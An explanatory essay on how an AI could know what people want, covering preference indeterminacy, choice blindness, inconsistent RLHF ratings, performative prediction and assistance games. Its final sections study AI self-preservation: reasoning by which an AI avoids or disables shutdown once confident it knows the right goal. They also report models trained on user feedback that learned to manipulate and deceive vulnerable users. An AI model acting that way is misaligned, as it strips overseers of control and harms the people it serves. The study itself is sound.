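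Quine's example matters little for everyday tasks, because someone who asks for a gavagai will get the same animal under either translation. The thief's desires are a more serious problem, because what an assistant should do depends on which interpretation it adopts. Even if it knew every physical fact about him, it might still find no single answer to whether he wants help with stealing.

### Addition and its rivals

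Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a doubt that goes further still. Suppose the user has never added a number as large as 57. She now adds 68 and 57 to count the wedding guests, and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she has made a mistake, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different rule, "quus":

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

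All her earlier sums fit both rules, so the sceptic can claim that the answer should be 5 by what she meant in the past. She might reply that she learned to add by counting, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. She might say that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke replies that her dispositions cover only a finite range of numbers and include dispositions to make mistakes, so they don't establish what she meant. The sceptic also allows evidence from inside her mind, such as images and feelings. According to Kripke's reading of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, even an omniscient observer would find no fact there that makes "plus" mean addition.

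Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, replied that some properties are more natural than others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. As *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* explains, Lewis held that we should interpret people as inclined to think in terms of green rather than grue. By the same principle, the user means addition.

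Philosophers disagree about whether naturalness is enough. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák, 2022) discusses an argument by Williams that naturalness can't exclude an interpretation on which ordinary sentences are about numbers. Kripke proposed instead that people can properly say someone means addition if her answers agree with those of the people around her.

The user and her assistant can agree on 125 without settling any of this, because people find addition the obvious way to continue, and AI models trained on their writing continue the same way. The caterer will receive the right number even if the sceptic is right that nobody can be certain what "plus" meant.

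Rules that leave ordinary cases unsettled cause more trouble. Suppose the user has told the assistant never to joke about her family, and the toast comes just after the ceremony. The groom's parents are now her family too, at least by marriage, but she may never have thought about whether her rule covers them. Either answer is natural, so a shared sense of what is natural doesn't help. The assistant can leave the groom's parents out of its jokes or ask her.

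## Wants that are not yet formed or never settled

If the assistant asks the user whether her rule against family jokes covers the groom's parents, she will probably answer. But if she has never thought about it, she may be deciding on the spot or making a polite guess. Social scientists have tried for decades to distinguish such answers from opinions that people already hold.

### Answers without opinions

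*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers that the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers were a poor guide to their later ones. Answers to a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business closely fitted a model in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

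Suppose 20% of people have a firm opinion on a question with two equally popular answers, and the rest toss a coin each time they are asked. Then 60% of people will give the same answer twice, and two thirds of those will have no opinion. The figure would also be 60% if everyone had an opinion but reported the wrong one about 28% of the time. Both models also predict that 40% of people will give the same answer three times running. Even a fourth interview would barely distinguish the models, because 30% of people would never have changed their answer in the first and 28% in the second.

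Under the first model, 80% of people have no want for an assistant to know, but under the second, everyone has one. An assistant that could correct for the slips would then satisfy them all.

Asking more questions about the same subject can help distinguish real views from random answers, because someone with an underlying view should lean the same way on most of them. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many survey questions in each broad area, such as moral issues, and concluded that most of the apparent instability was measurement error in single questions. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used Converse's own interviews to reject the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* found surprisingly stable policy preferences in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. These results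 are consistent with Jenke and King's view that people misreport stable preferences.

Non-attitudes therefore seem rarer than Converse thought, at least on broad issues. But averaging recovers only a general leaning, and someone can have a general leaning without a view on every detail. The user may reliably prefer warm speeches to witty ones but have no opinion about whether to greet the guests before or after thanking the caterers.

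### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer bet when they compared the two directly, but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they have to answer in money.

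Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind, rather than retrieving one from memory. The user might similarly choose the warm toast over the witty one when she reads them side by side, but give the witty one a higher mark out of ten. An AI could predict both answers perfectly and still not know which toast she wants. She may have a real preference that one of the questions distorts. If she immediately corrects one answer when she sees the conflict, that is some evidence that she does. If she shrugs, there may be no preference behind either answer.

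Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove the theorem about planners, has warned about methods that assume people already know what they want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person knows her own reward function, and an AI works with her to discover and maximize it. Armstrong imagines an AI asking a man what he really wants. The man says "money" and confirms it when asked if he is sure. If the AI took this as his true reward function, it would have no reason to ask anything else, and would pursue money at the expense of everything he cares about. An AI that treated the answer as a rough sketch would ask whether he would still want money if he couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised him.

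Armstrong thinks the assumption is harmless in many ordinary cases but disastrous when an AI pushes it to an extreme. An assistant that did this with a user who said "funny" might write two minutes of nothing but jokes.

### Defending choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces, 15 times each. Three of those times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the picture they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected at once to only 13% of the swaps. Otherwise they usually explained the choice they had not made, with as much confidence and detail as when they explained a real one. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

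In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a similar trick with AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers, and four times the next page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They let 91% of the swaps pass without objection. One participant had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The substituted answer described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

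But people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer. They then saw their choice, sometimes swapped for a picture they had not chosen, for five seconds before being asked to explain it. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. When later told about the swaps, they identified 83% of those they had not mentioned, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, including many they had not objected to. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

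Wu's participants may have done the same, since 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a company that records only the choice. That is true of the company's data, but it matters considerably for whether the participants had preferences. Even someone who really didn't notice a swap may have had a slight preference when she chose and then forgotten it.

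These experiments are therefore better evidence about people's reasons than about their wants. In Grassi and colleagues' study, eight of the ten people who never objected admitted making up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. If the user says she likes a draft because of its short sentences, the assistant shouldn't be too sure that this is why. It could check by writing another version that differs only in having longer sentences.

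### Raters who disagree with themselves

Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. They divide ratings into four types and illustrate each with a person who rated the same exchange differently on different occasions.

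| Type | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Rated a reply that merely repeated the question 47 and 1, perhaps after misreading it | Fix the task or screen the raters |
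| Genuine preference, not fully settled | Rated an answer about the character of people who lead insurrections 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with AI models, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent ratings, and the classification relies on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gives anyone a basis for a preference. One person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. She probably had no view about the right number, but she may still have wanted the ordinary greeting she got.

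Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. In 16.7% of cases, one person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. A person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of this difference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict therefore depends on whose ratings count, but this doesn't show that the remaining raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether removing inconsistent raters would produce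 better models is still an open question.

They also accept that many preferences are real, especially when one answer is clearly better than another. Even a constructed preference can be informative, since someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. They suggest four signs that a preference is genuine: it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related attitudes.

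An assistant could easily apply some of these tests. It could reverse the order of two drafts, or ask once whether to keep a joke and another time whether to cut it. But consistent answers don't guarantee that the assistant has understood the user. If she asks for a "personal" toast, meaning one that sounds like her, and the assistant thinks she means one full of private memories, it could misinterpret her answers even if they are consistent.

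### Open plans, hard choices and changes of self

People can lack a want without being confused or careless. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that plans are normally partial. People have limited time to think and can't foresee everything, so they commit to a general plan and fill in the details later. For example, a user might have decided to give a wedding toast but not how to open it. If she is waiting to hear what the best man says, the assistant would do better to write two openings than to choose one for her.

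She may also have thought about a detail as much as she cares to and still have no preference. Suppose one of her two possible last lines is moving and the other is witty. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the moving line would make it the better one. But she might improve its wording, agree that it is better than before, and still not prefer it to the witty line. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither better nor equal. Other philosophers consider them incomparable.

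In an invented example of how this can happen, the moving line scores 8 for warmth and 4 for wit, and the witty line scores 4 for warmth and 8 for wit.

| Weight on warmth and wit | Moving line | Moving line, slightly improved | Witty line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 40% and 60% | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

If both sets of weights are reasonable, neither line is better overall, even after the improvement. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests building AI agents that compare options under several sets of weights and treat a choice as hard when the results conflict. An agent with a single set of weights can find only that one option is better or that the options are exactly equal.

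Wang argues that data about people's choices can't show when a want is unformed or unsettled. Someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have had no preference until she thought it over and formed one. A long series of choices might show a little more than Wang allows. If a user choosing between two lines picked each about half the time, and a small improvement to one of them that she clearly noticed made no difference to her choices, the lines were probably not equal. But she would behave the same way if one line were better and she couldn't tell which.

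A minority of philosophers think that this is what happens in every hard choice. If they are right, there is a fact about which line is better, and a more capable AI might discover it. Wang disagrees and gives the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student had known exactly where each choice would lead, the decision would still have been hard. This seems to describe how such choices feel, but it doesn't prove that neither option was better.

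Some choices also change the person who has to judge them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses the decision to have a child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and it may change what they care about. The same could happen on a smaller scale if the user is terrified of public speaking and wants to say only two sentences. Giving a full toast might make her someone who enjoys speaking and is glad she did it. An AI might foresee both what she wants now and what she would want afterwards, but a better forecast wouldn't settle which of the two should count.

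### When a missing want limits an AI

The user would accept whichever of the two last lines the assistant picked, so the capability ceiling is 100% and a more capable assistant would do no better.

But picking arbitrarily is not always acceptable. Wang thinks it is fine when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but that it seems out of place for Sartre's student. Suppose the user can't decide whether to mention her late father in the toast. Guests would accept it either way, but she would be upset if the assistant decided without telling her. The assistant can still succeed by leaving the choice to her. If she then makes up her mind, her want was unformed rather than indeterminate.

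An unformed want can limit an AI because the user will judge the result by a standard she doesn't have yet. Suppose the toast could have any of four tones, and she will turn out to want them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, as with the four openings earlier. The table compares her with a user who already knows which tone she wants. It assumes the drafts reveal the first user's taste without changing it.

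| What the assistant does | She already knows | She will know when she reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one version | 40% | 40% |
| Asks which tone she wants | 100% | 40% if she admits she doesn't know |
| Shows the two likeliest versions and lets her choose | 70% | 70% |
| Shows one draft and revises it once | 100% | 70% to 100% |

If she doesn't know what she wants, asking her an open question doesn't help. It may even do harm, because she might name a tone at random to be helpful, and if the assistant follows it, the chance of success falls to 25%. A draft gives her something to react to. If she can tell only that the draft is wrong, the assistant tries the next most likely tone and succeeds 70% of the time. If seeing the wrong draft makes her realize what she wants, the revision always succeeds.

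Kim and colleagues saw this difference in tests with simulated users. They instructed two small models to help users work out what they wanted. One model, Llama, mostly asked clarifying questions, and its score for uncovering wants in a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0. The other, Qwen, offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. The test design partly explains the result, because the simulated users could not describe a want until the model had brought it up.

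The results of Kim and colleagues' test with 75 real people are less clear. Of those who used the model trained for this purpose, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the one with special instructions. These gaps amount to only a few people.

A draft can be just an outline or a sample paragraph. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that an AI show one of these before it works on the whole task, so the user can check the direction. Questions can also help someone form a want if they give her something concrete to consider. "Would you like it to be personal but restrained?" works much like a small draft. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people answered an interviewing tool's questions about what they would like to see online. They preferred the resulting feeds to those they had described themselves, and the process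 also helped them work out what kind of feed they wanted.

The table's assumption that drafts don't change her taste may be wrong. People often like an option more after choosing it, as *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes, and Wu cites evidence that swapped faces influenced people's later choices. If *A*(*y*) is the set of versions the user would accept after reading version *y*, the ceiling becomes

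$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\max_{y}P\big(y\in A(y)\mid C\big)\Big]$$

Suppose half of all users come to want whichever competent draft they read first, and the other half are like the user in the table. Sending one version then succeeds 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. This is higher than if all users were like the one in the table, even though the assistant knows no more about them, because its draft creates what half of them want. Whether an AI should influence people in this way is a separate question.

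### Predicting a want before it forms

People can predict a want before it exists. You may be sure that a friend will love a restaurant she has never heard of, because you know what she has enjoyed before. If the user rejected every emotional draft of her earlier speeches and settled on a restrained one, the assistant can write a restrained toast before she knows that she wants it. If its evidence makes that tone 95% likely, a single version has at most a 95% chance of being what she wants, even though she could not have said which tone she wanted if asked.

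This is a strong reply to the view that unformed wants are unknowable in principle. The assistant can't rely on the user's description of what she wants, but it may have plenty of other evidence. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said the trained model seemed to anticipate what they were thinking. The researchers also found a real reversal of preference in only four of the 75 conversations, so most people's wants seem to have developed in a fairly steady direction, at least within one short session. That makes prediction more plausible, although it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the direction before the conversation began.

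Constructed preferences are harder to foresee because they depend on circumstances as well as on the person. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) cites a study in which the preferences people showed in conversations with AI models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. To predict which toast the user will want, the assistant may need to know which draft she will read first and how she will feel that evening. It can choose the order of the drafts, but part of her reaction may depend on a conversation with her sister that hasn't happened yet.

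A correct prediction is usually enough for the toast, since she will judge the result by what she ends up wanting. But if she wants to make the decision herself, a prediction isn't enough, even if the assistant is almost certain that she will choose to mention her father. The assistant can write one version that mentions him and one that doesn't while she decides.

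## What happens when an AI acts on what it knows about a person

When an AI that knows a lot about someone speaks or acts, it can change the facts it knows. Suppose the assistant is almost certain that the user will mention her father in the toast, and tells her so. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, this prediction may change what she decides.

### Telling people what they will choose

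Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described people who would rather prove a prediction wrong than have the option they otherwise like best. Suppose a user values a warm draft at 6, a witty one at 4, and surprising the assistant at 3. If the assistant announces that she will choose the warm draft, she gets 6 by choosing it and 4 + 3 = 7 by choosing the witty one. If the assistant announces the witty draft, she gets 4 by choosing it and 6 + 3 = 9 by choosing the warm one. She is a strict contrarian because she values a surprise more than the 2-point difference between the drafts. If she valued a surprise at only 1, the assistant could announce the warm draft and be right.

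A strict contrarian does the opposite of whatever she is told she will do. When she has two options, nobody can correctly tell her which one she will choose, because she will then choose the other. An AI assistant can't avoid this by reversing its prediction at the last moment, since she contradicts whichever prediction it finally announces. A friend who overhears that prediction can still be certain what she will do, as long as he doesn't tell her.

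Scriven thought that even a secret prediction could fail:

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will choose the warm draft.
2. She has the same information and can do the same calculation, so she discovers the prediction.
3. She then chooses the witty draft.
4. The information therefore implied something false, or it implied nothing about her choice.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), by David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, points out that Scriven's argument assumes both sides have time to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the person will conclude about its prediction, while she has to work out what it will conclude about her. Suppose each needs one hour more than the other uses. If the predictor has ten hours, she needs eleven, but if she has eleven, the predictor needs twelve. No pair of times is enough for both, and only the side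 with the extra hour can finish. So for any predictor there could be a person it fails to predict, but it doesn't follow that there could be a person whom every predictor fails to predict.

This seems right, and it matters more for AI than it did in 1966. A user can't reproduce a large AI system's calculations in her head, so she can't use Scriven's method to defeat its secret predictions. She could still decide by tossing a coin, which would limit any predictor to 50% accuracy.

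If a person sees an AI act on a prediction about her, the prediction is no longer secret. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who looks at a driver's terrible record and refuses to cover him for collisions. The driver can tell what the agent expects, and may drive more carefully as a result. Similarly, an assistant that sends the user only the warm draft more or less reveals its prediction. It could keep the prediction secret by sending both drafts.

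### When an announced forecast can be accurate

Most people are not strict contrarians, and an assistant can announce a probability instead of a definite choice. Economists argued about whether forecasts undermine themselves long before AI. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, proved that an accurate public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

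Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Let *p* be the announced probability that the user will choose the warm draft, and *R*(*p*) the probability that she chooses it after hearing the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

$$R(p)=p$$

*R*(*p*) is at least *p* when *p* = 0 and at most *p* when *p* = 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, then *R*(*p*) must equal *p* for at least one value of *p* from 0 to 1.

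Suppose the user would choose the warm draft 80% of the time if she heard no forecast, but she likes to be a little surprising, so *R*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*.

| Announced chance of the warm draft | Chance that she then chooses it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 40% |

If the assistant announces its private forecast of 80%, the forecast becomes false, but an announcement of 60% is accurate. The 60% forecast is also less informative, because announcing it makes her harder to predict. By the formula for squared error given earlier, the expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the private forecast and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the public one.

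The theorem doesn't apply to a strict contrarian because her response jumps at 50%. She takes the witty draft whenever the announced chance of her taking the warm one is at least 50%, and the warm draft whenever it is lower, so no announcement is accurate. If her chance of taking the warm draft fell steeply but continuously around 50%, an accurate announcement would exist, but it would be close to 50% and she would learn almost nothing from it.

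The theorem also doesn't show that anyone can find the accurate forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster has to know people's whole response to the announcement, including how far they will believe it. Critics cited in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) doubt that real social responses are continuous often enough for the theorem to matter. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. A single user's response is plausibly continuous if she reacts to the exact number, but less plausibly so if she hears any forecast above 50% as "you think I will".

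Several different forecasts can also be accurate. Suppose another user is suggestible, and her response is *R*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Announcements of 0%, 50% and 100% would then all be accurate, and the assistant's choice among them determines how likely she is to give each toast. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that an AI could steer the world in this way towards outcomes that are easy to predict. The expected squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0 for the other two, so an assistant trained only to be accurate would have good reason to announce 0% or 100%, but no reason to prefer one over the other.

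### Making a prediction come true

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict people well. An AI can learn what they already do, or steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. If *D*(φ) is how people behave under the present model φ, and *D*(θ) is how they would behave under a new model θ, the new model's error splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

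A developer who sees only the total on the left can't tell which part made it small.

Training an AI to satisfy its users raises the same difficulty. One assistant might ask careful questions, learn that its user wants a restrained toast, and write it. Another might praise the kind of toast it finds easiest to write until its user wants that kind. If both users rate the result nine out of ten, training rewards both assistants equally.

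*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change and an AI that can help to change it. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now values this at −100, but once converted he would value each further dose at 100. If the AI adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If it also plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

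A more general theorem covers cases where the change is permanent. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after changing someone than it ever could without changing her, then changing her is the best policy over a long enough period. Suppose the assistant writes many speeches for a user, who gives them 7 out of 10 on average. It could instead use five speeches, which she rates 4 each, to get her used to a formula that she will then rate 8 every time. Over *n* speeches, leaving her taste alone earns 7*n* and changing it earns 8*n* − 20, which is higher once *n* exceeds 20.

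Having the AI plan only a short way ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so short-term planning strengthens the incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compare eight definitions of what the AI should aim for, and find problems with each. The table lists four of these definitions.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
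|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person's at the end | The AI can use any means of persuasion, since earlier objections don't count |
| The person's at the start | The AI pushes someone who dreams of being a poet into a life he then hates, or resists a legitimate change of mind |
| Every judgement the person could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing | Often the AI can only do nothing |

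An AI's influence on a person can be defined as the difference between how the person's wants develop with the AI and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. But nobody observes both, and the definition also covers a good teacher's influence, so it doesn't separate good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose judgement should count.

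Some experiments suggest that the danger is real. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. In this case, knowing more about users made the models' behaviour worse for some of them and harder for developers to detect.

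Evidence from real people is more ambiguous. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever they had first preferred. In another study, which followed 981 people for 28 days, daily conversations with an AI also shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. These people may have discovered that an AI was better company than they had feared, or the conversations may have changed what they wanted from company, and the shift would look the same in either case.

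Knowing more about someone doesn't always give an AI more influence. In the first session of *Tailored to you* (2026), people were less likely to take advice from a chatbot that remembered them or had their survey answers than from an ordinary one. Their willingness to take advice rose over later sessions in every group.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that developers accept some influence as unavoidable and set limits on it. Its five limits would stop an AI from deepening conflicts between a person's short-term wants and her values, leading her somewhere she will regret, changing her wants too far or too fast, making her factual mistakes worse, or closing off her options when it is unsure what she wants. The limit on changing her wants is

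$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

where θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for her wants at time *t*, π for what the AI does, π₀ for a baseline to compare it with, *d* for the distance between two sets of wants, and *B* for the total change allowed. A second rule caps the change at any one step.

The proposal is more a list of what developers would need to measure than a method they could use now. Nobody can observe θ directly, and the right baseline depends on the case. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor. The paper acknowledges that for someone with an addiction, leaving her wants alone may be the wrong standard. The formula also compares averages. If an assistant randomly pushed the user towards jokes or solemnity, her average taste might stay the same, and the formula would show no influence.

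### Choices the AI can't make for someone

Suppose the assistant knows for certain that the user would choose to mention her father in a toast. Mentioning him is worth 10 to her, and making the decision herself is worth another 5. She gets 10 if the assistant includes him without asking, and 15 if it asks first. The formula for the value of information assigns asking a value of zero, since the assistant already knows the answer. It should still ask, because she also values making the decision herself.

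People often want to do something themselves rather than be given the result. Someone doing a crossword is trying to find the solution, but she doesn't want to be told it. Similarly, a user's sister may want a toast that the user wrote herself. Even an assistant that could predict every word of that toast couldn't supply it, because its text would replace the effort that the sister cares about. It could still remind the user of stories or tell her that the second paragraph is too long.

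Such wants limit what the assistant can do with its knowledge, however much it knows. They don't show that it is ignorant of anything. The user can lift the limit by saying "you choose", if all she wanted was control over who decides. But the assistant can't get around the limit by steering her choice. If it shows her a beautiful draft with her father in it and a clumsy one without him, she will pick the first, and she may reasonably feel that the assistant decided for her.

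### Why an uncertain AI would let people stop it

Some researchers want to keep AI under human control by relying on its ignorance of what people want. They model the AI and a person as partners in an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Armstrong criticised. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles: the AI's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first method for solving such games on a large scale. AssistanceZero gave effective help in the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, so an assistant can be useful even if it begins with very little idea of what someone is building.

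Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an assistance game to ask whether an AI would let people switch it off. In their off-switch game, the AI can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person approve or stop it. Let *U* be what the action is worth to the person, with 0 for doing nothing. If she approves exactly when *U* is at least 0, the advantage of letting her decide is

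$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\ge 0$$

This can't be negative, because she stops only the actions that would have been bad for her. It is positive whenever the AI is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

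The advantage shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the value is between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob misheard or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is now worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45-0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5=40.5-41\varepsilon$$

which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation for the other cases gives this table.

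| What Rob believes the hotel is worth | Booking at once | Asking, if her answers are reliable | Error rate above which Rob does better not to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Rob might still be willing to listen to Alice without letting her decide. At an error rate of 2%, a "no" from her would leave about a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel. The hotel is worth 45 on average if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't, so booking would be worth about 2.8 on average, and Rob would book anyway. Neth adds that an AI might not even be willing to listen if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, since new evidence may mislead it, or if it isn't certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly.

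Neth accepts that an AI is right to overrule someone whose answer is probably a mistake, if the AI's starting beliefs are reasonable. But researchers turned to AIs that are uncertain about what people want because they could not write down exactly what that is, and writing down the right starting beliefs about it is presumably just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill. Russell imagines an AI whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange.

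### After the AI has learned all it can

In the last row of the hotel table, the AI knows everything relevant about what Alice wants, so it gains nothing by deferring to her, apart from any value she places on deciding for herself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI may resist shutdown even before it reaches that point, because it can foresee getting there.

In its example, the AI thinks that one of three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, is the right one, and gives each a probability of one third. (A utility function, like a reward function, gives each outcome a number.) The AI comes to favour *U*₁ and starts acting on it, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It believes that they are acting on the right function, so it concludes that *U*₁ is wrong and that *U*₂ and *U*₃ are equally likely. Here are its options, with invented values:

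| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing *U*₁ | 0 |
| Pursues *U*₂ alone, or *U*₃ alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Compromises between *U*₂ and *U*₃ | 6 |
| Lets the programmers switch it off and pursue the right one themselves | 8 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which is right, then pursues it | 10 |

If the AI had no way to learn which goal is right, it would accept shutdown even though it is better than people at pursuing any given goal, because they know which goal is right. If it could learn what they know, they would lose that advantage, and the AI would rather stay on, learn it, and then act.

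A designer might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn which function is right by watching people. Arbital replies that this would defeat the purpose. The AI defers because it expects people to behave in ways that suit whichever function is right, and if they do, it can learn from their behaviour. The AI would average out any doubt that no evidence could settle, and act as though it had one fixed goal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a similar problem themselves. An AI with other sources of information might prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide.

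In 2022 a defender of the uncertainty approach replied that the example is alarming only if the AI's list leaves out the right utility function. If the list includes it and the AI reasons well, the AI is correct that people will be better off if the AI stays on, so its refusal to shut down does them no harm. On this view, the real dangers are bad starting beliefs and competition that leads developers to select AI systems more for getting things done than for having accurate beliefs.

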